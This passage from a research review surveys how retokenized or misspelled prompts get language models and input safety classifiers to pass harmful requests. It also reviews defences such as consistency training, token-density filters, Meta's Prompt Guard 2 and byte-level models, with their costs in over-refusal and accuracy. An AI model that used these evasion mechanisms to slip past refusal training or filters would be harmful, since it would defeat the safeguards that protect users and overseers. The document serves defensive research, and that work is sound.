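$$D_{\mathrm{rep}}(t_c, t_i) = \frac{1}{|S||K|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\sum_{j \in K}\frac{\|h^{\ell}_{j,\theta}(t_i) - h^{\ell}_{j,\mathrm{ref}}(t_c)\|^2}{\|h^{\ell}_{j,\mathrm{ref}}(t_c)\|^2}$$

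S is the set of layers, and K is the set of positions. End-of-prompt matching uses every layer at the last prompt position, where models mainly represent refusal. Prompt-and-reply matching also covers the reply positions.

### Unsafe replies and over-refusal after training

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B for 700 steps on 5,600 prompts. About 28% of these came from 320 harmful AdvBench requests, which the model saw roughly five times each, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The retokenized prompts averaged 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical ones. For each trained model, the researchers ran a new search for tokenizations that evade refusal, using 200 harmful requests held out of training. They measured over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

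| Training | Unsafe response rate | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Control: canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok at a rate of 0.3 | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Output matching, full predictions | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Output matching, written tokens only | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| End-of-prompt matching | 3.8% | 6.4% |

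Training on retokenized prompts cut the unsafe response rate by roughly a factor of ten or more. With consistency training, the model refused harmless requests about as often as before, so it had not simply learned to refuse requests more often in general.

The small differences between consistency methods mean little, because the unsafe response rate over three training runs ranged from 1% to 3% for output matching and from 1% to 8% for end-of-prompt matching. The high over-refusal rate for supervised fine-tuning comes from a single run, and two further runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%. StochasTok did worse than the control when the HarmBench classifier was the judge, so it is unclear whether light splitting helped.

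Ordinary fine-tuning can make the problem worse. When the researchers trained the same model on canonical instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday tasks, its unsafe response rate under chosen retokenization rose from 40% to 50%. A developer who adapts a model to a harmless task might weaken its refusal of fragmented requests without noticing any change in how it responds to ordinary ones.

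### What the training data had to contain

Light retokenization gave much less protection. When Wolf and colleagues used output matching on prompts with only 1.28 times the canonical number of tokens, the unsafe response rate was 16.5%, compared with 2.0% for the usual heavier splitting.

The training data also had to include harmful prompts. A model trained by output matching on harmless prompts alone still gave unsafe replies to 31.5% of requests, even though training had made its internal state much less sensitive to retokenization. At the last prompt position in the final layer, the normalized squared distance between randomly retokenized and canonical harmful prompts fell from 0.454 to 0.106. Including harmful prompts in the training data reduced it to 0.014.

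This result is evidence that failed word reconstruction is not the main cause of missed refusals, because training on harmless prompts should have given the model practice at reading fragments. But those prompts may have contained few of the words that make requests harmful, and the improvement was smaller on harmful text. After training on harmless prompts, the distance at layer 16 was still 0.311 for harmful prompts, compared with 0.129 for harmless ones.

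A model trained on harmful prompts alone refused too often, declining 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. The exact share of harmful prompts in the training mix seems to matter less, since end-of-prompt matching gave similar protection against retokenization when that share was 10%, 28.6% or 50%.

Wolf and colleagues also tested whether extra retokenizations could replace varied prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B by output matching, using either all the prompts or an eighth of them, and sampled its replies instead of always taking the most probable token.

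| Training data | Unsafe: AdvBench | Unsafe: WildJailbreak | Change in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.4% | 32.4% | n/a |
| All prompts, 8 retokenizations each | 2.2% | 16.1% | −7.5 points |
| One eighth, 8 retokenizations each | 6.0% | 17.8% | −15.9 points |
| One eighth, 64 retokenizations each | 20.6% | 39.9% | −25.9 points |

The researchers tested the models on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests that they did not use in training. The model trained on few prompts with many retokenizations was less safe on these requests than the untrained model. Extra retokenizations evidently don't replace new prompts, which makes sense because they add no new content.

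The last row may exaggerate the harm, because sampling more retokenizations also reduced the weight on the canonical prompt from 1/3 to 1/17. The same change in weights did little harm in prompt-and-reply matching, where the unsafe response rate on AdvBench stayed between 1.3% and 2.6% however many prompts the researchers used. They ran each of these experiments only once.

### Losses in accuracy

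Consistency training lowered benchmark accuracy in every model, by amounts that varied widely with the model and the method.

| Model | Matching method | General knowledge | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Output | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| | End of prompt | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| | Prompt and reply | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Output | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
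| | End of prompt | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| | Prompt and reply | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Output | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| | End of prompt | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| | Prompt and reply | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

OLMo-2 lost only a few percentage points with output matching, but it lost 5.8, 12.8 and 18.5 points with supervised fine-tuning on retokenized prompts. Wolf and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does more damage because it trains the model on answers from a dataset, while consistency training uses the model's own replies.

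The smaller models lost more, especially at following instructions. A developer would be unlikely to accept a 20-point drop to prevent an attack that most users can't carry out. End-of-prompt matching also damaged the replies. After this training, 29% of Gemma's answers to safe XSTest prompts were degenerate, for example a single repeated token.

Over-refusal also increased in Llama, where the share of safe prompts refused rose from 6% to 19% with output matching and to 18% with prompt-and-reply matching. Neither method increased over-refusal in Gemma.

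Some of these side effects may be avoidable. In one experiment, Wolf and colleagues replaced the two worst retokenizations with an average that gives more weight to larger departures. Llama then refused 8% of safe prompts instead of 19%, and lost 14.0 points on following instructions instead of 21.6, with similar protection against retokenization. They ran this version only once, so the improvement may not be reliable.

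### Transfer to misspellings and other attacks

Training on retokenized prompts also protected OLMo-2 against random misspellings, although the training included no character edits. With eight random substitutions in each harmful request, the unsafe response rate fell from 19.5% to zero with output matching and to 1.0% with end-of-prompt matching. Training on harmless prompts alone raised it to 26.5%.

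This supports Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat unusual tokenizations as misspellings. It is also useful in practice, since any user can misspell a word.

The output-matched model did not achieve this by refusing all misspelled text, because its refusal rate on misspelled harmless instructions was unchanged. Its refusal rate on misspelled XSTest prompts did rise by 6.4 points. These comparisons are uncertain because the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. On misspelled prompts, this method missed 7% to 30.5% of refusals, with the largest share missed in the models with the lowest reported refusal rates.

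Wolf and colleagues got mixed results against two attacks that search for effective changes to a request's text. One adds a suffix and the other edits characters. The table gives unsafe response rates.

| Model | Matching method | Chosen retokenization | Added suffix | Chosen character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 40.0% | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| | Output | 2.8% | 81.6% | 41.6% |
| | End of prompt | 3.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
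| | Prompt and reply | 4.0% | 74.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 32.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| | Output | 0.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| | End of prompt | 1.5% | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| | Prompt and reply | 0.5% | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.5% |
| | Output | 9.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| | End of prompt | 4.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| | Prompt and reply | 9.5% | 76.0% | 2.5% |

Output matching made OLMo-2 and Gemma considerably more vulnerable to added suffixes. Only end-of-prompt matching lowered the rate of unsafe replies to requests with a suffix in all three models, and Gemma's drop seems to be partly due to degenerate, unusable replies, which the researchers don't count as unsafe. After this training, 41% of Gemma's replies to these requests were degenerate. Before the researchers excluded degenerate replies, Gemma's unsafe rate was 64.0%, compared with 46.5% for the untrained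 model.

The earlier *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that matching outputs defended better against jailbreaks than matching activations, although matching activations barely affected refusals of harmless requests. Wolf and colleagues think matching activations may suit retokenization better because every version of the prompt contains the same text. A jailbreak usually adds or changes text, so there is less reason for the model's activations to match those for the original prompt.

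Even for retokenization, the effect of training depends partly on the type of text. Output matching reduced OLMo-2's median sensitivity to retokenization by 73% on new instructions, but by only 34 to 41% on Wikipedia prose, code and arithmetic. A model trained this way might therefore respond less consistently when a harmful request appears inside a program or a long document.

### The refusal signal after training

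Wolf and colleagues applied the refusal probe described in the previous section to the trained versions of OLMo-2. They had fitted the probe on the untrained model and did not refit it. They gave each model the tokenizations that the search had chosen against that model.

| Training | Harmful requests the probe marked as harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| Output matching, harmless prompts only | 33.3% |
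| Output matching, written tokens only | 79.4% |
| Output matching, full predictions | 92.1% |
| End-of-prompt matching | 98.4% |

The signal therefore remained after retokenization in the models that refused reliably, and it stayed in directions that the original probe could read. The 98.4% score is unsurprising because end-of-prompt matching trains the same vector that the probe reads. The 92.1% score for output matching is more informative because that method trains only the model's predictions.

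A model that treated all fragmented prompts as harmful would also score well here, and the researchers did not report the probe's results on retokenized harmless prompts. Their distance measurements suggest that at least the output-matching model is unlikely to behave this way. In its final layer, the average squared distance between retokenized and canonical harmless prompts was only 0.054, so most of these prompts probably stayed on the harmless side of the probe's threshold.

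These results don't show whether the training strengthened the model's recognition of harm in fragmented text or the link between that recognition and refusal. The harmfulness test proposed in the previous section would help distinguish these two effects if it were run before and after training.

### A large set of unsuccessful repairs

Li and colleagues tried to repair five models by training them on prompts fragmented with character edits, and reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They compared 68 combinations of model and training settings, using 55 trained models.

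Some of the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. The researchers could rule out the number of training prompts as an explanation for the results in three model families. No DPO setting reliably eliminated unsafe replies in any of these families across random seeds and sets of training prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning eliminated unsafe replies in three of the five model families, but only by making the models refuse harmless prompts too. Li and colleagues call this global collapse and propose a paired test, Conv-Benign, to tell it apart from a selective repair. They conclude that the missing fragmented prompts are "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair under their training method.

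The experiments give stronger evidence that training on canonical prompts is not sufficient than that training on misspelled ones is necessary. OLMo-2 learned to resist random misspellings from retokenized prompts alone. But Wolf and colleagues found that some kind of fragmented harmful prompt was needed, since neither canonical prompts nor retokenized harmless ones gave much protection.

Several differences could explain why only one of the two groups achieved a selective repair, but the most important may be the responses the models were trained to imitate. In consistency training, a fragmented harmless prompt is paired with the model's normal helpful reply, so the model doesn't learn to refuse text just because it is fragmented. If a training set instead pairs fragmented text mainly with refusals, a model can reduce its loss by refusing anything fragmented. The model that Wolf and colleagues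 trained only on harmful prompts refused in a similarly indiscriminate way, even when the text wasn't fragmented.

The two groups also prepared their models for different attacks. Li and colleagues used character edits aimed at safety-related words, which are harder to handle than random misspellings and can remove information the model needs. Wolf and colleagues had mixed results against chosen character edits. Output matching lowered the unsafe response rate from 48.0% to 17.0% in Llama but only from 50.0% to 41.6% in OLMo-2, and end-of-prompt matching raised it from 8.5% to 15.5% in Gemma. The two groups therefore disagree less than the headline results suggest, because the near-complete repair applies to retokenization and random misspellings.

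The studies also differed in how much of each model the training could change. Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They set the rank to 16, which limits how complex that addition can be. Wolf and colleagues updated all the weights in their main experiments, but a small addition can also produce some selective repair. When they used LoRA at rank 16, heavy retokenization brought OLMo-2's unsafe response rate down to 12.0%, compared with 49.0% for a control trained on identical canonical copies. The model refused 9.0% of safe XSTest prompts, about the same as the control's 8.6%.

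The choice of models also matters. Wolf and colleagues had their clearest success with OLMo-2, which was not among the five models that Li and colleagues tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, output matching tripled over-refusal, a milder version of the pattern that Li and colleagues found. Both groups used Gemma-3-4B, so it would suit a direct comparison. Researchers could train it by output matching on harmful and harmless prompts with the same kinds of character edits, then test it against the attack that Li and colleagues used. If Gemma then gave fewer unsafe replies but still answered misspelled harmless prompts, the training objective would be the most likely explanation for the earlier failures.

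## Input filters and safety classifiers that have their own tokenizers

Many services run a separate classifier that screens each prompt before the main model receives it. The classifier is usually much smaller than the main model and has its own tokenizer, so the two can split a misspelled word differently. For example, the classifier might split "tabel" into four fragments and the main model might split it into two. Even when both split a word the same way, the larger model may be better at reconstructing it, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared three sizes of Qwen. The classifier can therefore miss a misspelled harmful request that the main model still interprets correctly.

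A mismatch between the filter's tokenizer and the model's matters for character edits but not for retokenization, because a filter normally receives text rather than tokens. Someone who can retokenize a prompt is also usually running the model themselves and can leave the filter out.

A safety classifier's mistakes have fewer possible causes than a chat model's, because it only scores the prompt and has no separate refusal step that could fail. If it misses a harmful request with a misspelled word, it either didn't reconstruct the word or scored the request's harm too low.

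### How Unigram chooses a segmentation

In 2025, researchers found that small character edits fooled classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but mostly failed against those with Unigram tokenizers. WordPiece splits each word from left to right, always taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits, and BPE applies its merges in a fixed order. Neither revises an early choice that leaves awkward fragments later, whereas Unigram compares complete segmentations.

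Every entry v in a Unigram vocabulary has a probability p(v), estimated from the tokenizer's training text. The probability of a segmentation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i)$$

The tokenizer normally picks the most probable segmentation. It doesn't have to list them all, because it can move through the string and keep only the best way of reaching each position j:

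$$B(j) = \max_{i<j} B(i)\,p(x_{i+1:j}), \qquad B(0) = 1$$

Here x with the subscript i+1:j is the piece of text between positions i and j.

Suppose a user leaves out a space and types "tableand". Suppose too that the toy BPE tokenizer has an extra merge, e+a, which it learned before bl+e. The last letter of "table" then joins the first letter of "and", which blocks the merges that would complete "table", and the result is ta, bl, ea, n, d. A Unigram tokenizer with some invented probabilities would compare the two segmentations like this:

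| Segmentation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| table, and | 0.01 × 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ta, bl, ea, n, d | 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The Unigram tokenizer keeps both words whole. It scores each possible split by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, so every extra piece lowers the score, and the tokenizer tends to favour a few familiar pieces over many fragments.

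This helps only when the string still contains the correctly spelled word. "Tabel" doesn't contain "table", so Unigram also splits it into fragments. Classifiers with different tokenizers also tend to come from different base models, so the tokenizers alone may not explain the 2025 result.

### Counting characters per token

Fragmentation can itself be a warning sign. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) proposed a filter that flags a prompt if it averages too few characters per token. Encoded text contains few of the common strings that have their own BPE tokens, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces.

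In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, an average of 2.1. The filter flags text that averages below 2.92 with this tokenizer, so it passes the original and flags the cipher.

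The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways, including Base64, reversed text and digits in place of similar-looking letters. With one threshold per tokenizer, the filter distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.7 to 99.9% accuracy across four tokenizers. The filter needs no extra model, since the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

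Ordinary misspellings would have to add 82 tokens to the King passage to bring it below the threshold. If every misspelled word added three tokens, as "tabel" does in the toy tokenizer, that would take 28 misspelled words, or about a quarter of the passage. The filter therefore detects ciphers but would probably let through most of the misspelled requests in this literature.

The reported accuracy is also a poor guide to false alarms in real use, because about five in six of the test prompts were encoded, far more than in normal traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were encoded, a filter that caught all of these but also flagged 1% of ordinary prompts would flag 100 encoded prompts and 999 ordinary ones out of every 100,000. Zychlinski and Kainan don't describe a separate test set, but fitting a single threshold to so many prompts is unlikely to cause much overfitting. A bigger concern is how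 well the filter would work on text unlike their English prompts.

They did not test code or names separately. Code often contains symbols, abbreviations and random strings that tokenizers split into short tokens, and a developer may have an innocent reason to paste in Base64. Names matter most in the version of the filter for partly encoded prompts, which checks a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. A surname that splits into five two-letter tokens would average 2.0 characters per token and trigger the filter by itself. A long prompt contains hundreds of windows, and each one could produce a false positive.

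Some languages would trigger the filter constantly. As Ghosh and Jyothi found, Qwen's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so an ordinary Gujarati sentence would average not much more than one character per token, against a threshold of 2.69. Zychlinski and Kainan saw the same problem with Chinese and Arabic. Their solution is to run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which often splits a single Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. Decoded one at a time, these tokens produce more characters than the original text contains:

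$$\frac{\sum_{t} \text{len}(\text{decode}(t))}{\text{len}(p)} > 1$$

where p is the prompt and t runs over its GPT-2 tokens. A three-character Chinese greeting, for instance, becomes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so the ratio is at least 2. For ordinary English the ratio is exactly 1. This identifies the script so that the filter can leave such text alone, but it doesn't reveal whether a Chinese or Arabic prompt has been encoded, a case the researchers set aside.

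### Cleaning up the prompt

A service can also try to undo the fragmentation. This is easy for retokenization, because a service that accepts token IDs can decode them into text and tokenize it again.

Character edits are harder to handle. Text normalization replaces unusual characters or spellings with standard ones. NFKC, a common Unicode procedure, turns mathematical bold letters into plain ones but leaves a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" unchanged, so homoglyphs require a separate table of look-alikes. Both steps can destroy information. NFKC changes x² to x2, and a poorly designed look-alike table would garble real Russian words. A spelling corrector could repair "tabel" but might also change surnames, variable names or a misspelling the user is asking about. Normalizing only the filter's copy of the prompt avoids harming the main model's answers but causes some false alarms.

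*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several early defences on open models, most with about 7 billion parameters. The attack added a machine-generated string of near-gibberish to harmful requests, so the results apply only indirectly to misspellings.

One defence flagged prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. It caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless prompts, or 8.9% when it checked them in ten-token windows. Perplexity seems to work less well for detecting encoded text. In tests with three small models, Zychlinski and Kainan found that it did not clearly separate encoded from ordinary prompts, perhaps because some encodings, such as binary, are repetitive and easy to predict.

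Another defence had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the main model saw it. For the chat model Vicuna, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without the added string. It also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by about 10 to 15%, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the prompt instead of rewriting it. Paraphrasing might help with misspelled requests by giving the main model ordinary spelling, but only if the paraphrasing model can read them.

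The third defence was retokenization, which used BPE-dropout at a rate of 0.4 to split text randomly. The attack string was thought to depend on an exact sequence of tokens, which random splitting would disrupt. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Model | With attack string: ordinary tokens | With attack string: split tokens | No attack string: ordinary tokens | No attack string: split tokens |
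|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Splitting weakened the attack on two models but almost doubled Vicuna's failure rate on plain harmful requests. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, also fell from 54.4% to 47.6%. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models trained to refuse properly tokenized requests are "not good at abstaining when the proper tokenization is disrupted". Random splitting is therefore a poor defence for a model that hasn't been trained on split text. Geh and colleagues later showed that attackers could exploit the same problem.

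### Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta is one of the few developers to have described changing how a filter tokenizes text. According to a 2024 SC Media report, outside researchers got altered prompts past Meta's first Prompt Guard classifier 99.8% of the time, and Meta reportedly acknowledged the problem. Prompt Guard is built on Microsoft's mDeBERTa, which has a Unigram tokenizer, so Unigram evidently doesn't protect a classifier from every alteration.

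Meta's replacement for Prompt Guard, Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, has a modified tokenizer intended to resist fragmented tokens and inserted spaces, according to its model card. Meta tells developers to switch to the new model in its *Prompt Guard* documentation. The wider security system that includes Prompt Guard 2 is used in production at Meta, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025).

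| Version | AUC, English | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The first version already had a high AUC, but some harmless prompts scored higher than most attacks. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, the classifier therefore missed almost four-fifths of the attacks.

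Meta attributes this improvement to a new training objective, which penalizes the classifier for being overconfident about harmless prompts. It also expanded the training data, so the improvement shouldn't be credited to the new tokenizer. The model card has no separate results for fragmented prompts and no explanation of how the tokenizer works. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test, but they can download the classifier and try their own fragmented prompts. Running the same classifier with the old and new tokenizers would isolate the effect of the change.

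Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. It isn't designed to flag a plainly worded harmful request, even if it is spelled correctly, so better tokenization would not make it a filter for the misspelled requests in this literature.

### Jigsaw's Perspective API

Some classifiers don't use a fixed vocabulary. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is, mainly for websites that moderate discussions. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that takes raw bytes as input, partly because classifiers with fixed vocabularies handle misspellings and disguised words poorly.

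The model learns how to group bytes as part of its training. It divides the text into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, gives each block a vector X and a score, and converts the scores at each position i into weights P that add up to 1. It then mixes the blocks that cover the position:

$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}$$

In "table", the blocks covering the letter b are "b", "bl", "tab" and "tabl". In "tabel", they are "b", "be", "tab" and "tabe". Two of the four blocks are the same in both spellings, except that an earlier step blends in neighbouring bytes. A typo therefore changes part of the mixture, whereas in the toy BPE tokenizer it replaces the whole token for "table".

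To test this, the researchers replaced letters in English comments with look-alike characters at rates from 0 to 50%. All the models had similar AUCs on clean text and got worse as the rate rose, but the byte-level model beat every alternative at every rate above zero. One alternative, a version of Google's BERT, had also trained on Jigsaw's large collection of comments, so familiarity with online comments doesn't fully explain the advantage. Further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced reversed most of the decline in both the byte-level model and the smallest version of mT5, a Google model with subword tokens. The byte-level model recovered its original AUC of 0.860, while mT5 reached 0.845, 0.021 below its score on clean text.

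This robustness came with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary English, where the byte-level model had an AUC of 0.977 on Jigsaw's own data, compared with 0.982 for the specialized BERT model. Across 12 languages, however, the larger byte-level model averaged 0.919 and the BERT model 0.840.

The obfuscation test doesn't describe the service that most people used, because it covered English and a model with 102 million parameters. In December 2021, Jigsaw deployed a model with 268 million parameters, initially for ten other languages, and kept the existing English model. Lees and colleagues also caution that their artificial substitutions don't represent realistic attacks. *Critical Perspectives*, an independent study by Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, tested the updated Perspective on a set of deliberately difficult examples and found "troubling shortcomings".

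Results for a hosted service can also go out of date without warning. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A published score for misspelled text may therefore come from a model that Jigsaw had already replaced.

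Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers will still be able to study those scores, but unless Jigsaw releases the model, nobody will be able to score new misspellings of the texts after that date.

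## Comparisons with byte-level models

Some language models, like Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, read raw bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary is the main reason that chat models answer misspelled harmful requests, a model without one should refuse those requests more reliably. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published measurements of how often a byte-level language model refuses harmful requests, misspelled or not. The available evidence covers how these models work, how much compute they use and how well they handle altered but harmless text.

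### Two meanings of "byte-level"

Many tokenizers described as byte-level still have a large vocabulary, because they use BPE to merge bytes into longer tokens. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 entries, only 256 of which are single bytes. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, yet Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, calculate that 99.4% of Chinese characters never reach this model as separate bytes.

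A byte-level model reads text as individual bytes, without merging them into larger tokens. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, turns any string into bytes numbered from 0 to 255, and the model learns an embedding for each number. The word "table" becomes five bytes, and "tabel" becomes the same five with the last two swapped. In the toy BPE tokenizer described earlier, the two spellings share no tokens.

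The drawback of byte-level models is that their input sequences are longer. Qwen's tokenizer averages 4.35 bytes per token in English, so a byte-level model has to process more than four times as many symbols for the same text. The main designs differ in how they deal with this.

### Three ways to process bytes

The simplest byte-level model is an ordinary transformer with one position per byte. It needs no new components, but every layer has to process a longer sequence than it would with subword tokens.

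Other designs group bytes into patches. A small encoder reads the bytes and passes one vector per patch to a large transformer, which does most of the computation. A small decoder then turns the results back into bytes. The large transformer therefore processes a sequence about as short as a tokenized one.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) sets patch boundaries by predicted entropy. A small separate language model estimates the probability of each possible next byte v, given the bytes before position i, and the entropy measures how uncertain that prediction is:

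$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log_2 p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

A new patch starts at position i if the entropy H is above a threshold. Two equally likely bytes give an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 give 4 bits. Entropy is usually high at the start of a word, where many letters are possible, and low after "tabl", where "e" is almost certain.

H-Net learns its boundaries along with the rest of the model. As Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, it compares the encoder's vector for each byte with the one before:

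$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right)$$

Here q and k are learned projections of the two vectors. A patch starts wherever p is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or negative, so bytes with similar vectors stay in the same patch.

Some models make each word a patch. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes the largest of these, a 70-billion-parameter model from the AI developer Aleph Alpha.

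### Converting existing models

Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have converted existing subword models instead.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues made the most direct conversion to a byte-level model, in November 2026. They deleted every multi-byte token from Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, which left 384 entries including special symbols and placeholders. The model already had an embedding for each single byte, so they kept those embeddings and all the inner layers. At first it read text badly, because it had rarely received ordinary words as bytes. They then trained it on dictionary entries, conversations and Wikipedia text, which took about 1,430 GPU-hours.

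The converted model showed no detectable loss on four comparisons, including competition mathematics and programming. It lost 4 to 6 points on others, such as a Chinese knowledge test and an instruction-following test. Without step-by-step reasoning, its score on CUTE, a benchmark of tasks such as inserting letters into words, rose from 75.2 to 84.0.

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a model that uses patches. They first froze the large transformer and trained the new encoder, decoder and boundary predictor to imitate the original model, then trained all the parts together. Training took about 216 billion bytes of text in total, compared with about 7 billion for the 27B conversion. Bolmo scored 40.7 on code, slightly above the original's 39.5, but 48.9 on mathematics, down from 55.3. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap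 to the further training, not to the switch to bytes.

Bolmo's boundary predictor has to look one byte ahead because subword tokenizers use later text to decide where a token ends. A tokenizer may end a token after "Wor" in "Wor!", but not in "World!", although the two strings are identical up to that point. With one byte of lookahead, the predictor quickly learned to match more than 99% of the original tokenizer's decisions.

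Bao and colleagues converted Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B into versions of H-Net. They trained the encoder to turn the bytes of each token into a vector close to that token's original embedding:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert e_k - \hat{e}_k \rVert^2$$

where N is the number of tokens, e is the original embedding and ê is the encoder's vector at the token's last byte. Next, they trained the model to match the original's predictions, and then trained the boundary predictor on the original tokenizer's boundaries. The resulting model reads bytes but still writes tokens. A second stage replaces its output layer so that it writes bytes too. The fully converted Llama lost an average of 2.9 points on eight benchmarks after training on 125 billion bytes.

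Without the alignment step, accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 70.7% to 31.2%. The inner layers of a converted model evidently still depend on vectors that resemble the embeddings of whole subword tokens.

### Accuracy on altered code

Byte-level models often lose less accuracy than subword models when the text changes, but the advantage varies with the kind of change. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models with 7 billion parameters on short programming problems. They changed function names, formatting, syntax or descriptions without changing the task. Each problem had five altered versions, and a model's score counted its worst result among the five.

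| Model | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 32.9% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Bytes only | 26.2% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Bytes, with token-based training | 32.9% | 19.1% | 58% |
| Bytes, with neural compression in training | 30.5% | 19.8% | 65% |

The worst-case score is strict, since a model that solved each version independently 90% of the time would solve all five only 59% of the time. The benchmark is also small, so the 3.8-point gap between the first two models on altered prompts amounts to about six problems.

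The models in the last two rows read bytes when in use, but 90% of their training examples were compressed, into ordinary subword tokens for one model and by a small neural compressor for the other. Compression let them see more text for the same computation. The model trained mostly on tokens matched the subword model on original prompts, so the byte-only model's low score there is probably due to how little text it saw rather than to a basic weakness of reading bytes.

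The byte models' advantage came mainly from changes to whitespace and indentation. Such changes can considerably alter a subword model's tokens, but they are very different from misspelling the important word in a request.

### Accuracy on misspelled and spaced-out text

Bao and colleagues tested changes closer to misspellings, using a multiple-choice test in which the model picks how a passage continues. Before any training on altered text, their converted models were no more robust overall than the originals. On a measure of how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps after the changes, Llama scored 59.7, its partly converted version 59.1 and its fully converted version 55.4.

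They then trained three Llama models on altered text for ten epochs. The fully byte-level model in this comparison had a new output layer but hadn't gone through the last step of conversion.

| Test text | Subword model | Reads bytes, writes tokens | Reads and writes bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71.90% | 73.58% | 70.90% |
| Spaces between characters | 46.59% | 56.07% | 55.64% |
| Characters missing | 59.32% | 58.30% | 51.74% |
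| Characters repeated | 58.55% | 56.38% | 50.57% |
| Random capitals | 57.61% | 56.40% | 60.70% |
| All capitals | 64.10% | 67.68% | 64.71% |

Both byte models learned to read spaced-out text much better, while the subword model did not improve on its original 46.62%. Bao and colleagues attribute this to a "hard bottleneck" in the fixed vocabulary. One training run is weak evidence for a hard limit, especially since Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its benchmark performance on single-character tokens without special training.

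The subword model did best when characters were missing or repeated, the changes in the table most like ordinary typing errors. A byte-level model therefore doesn't necessarily handle misspellings better, even after training on them.

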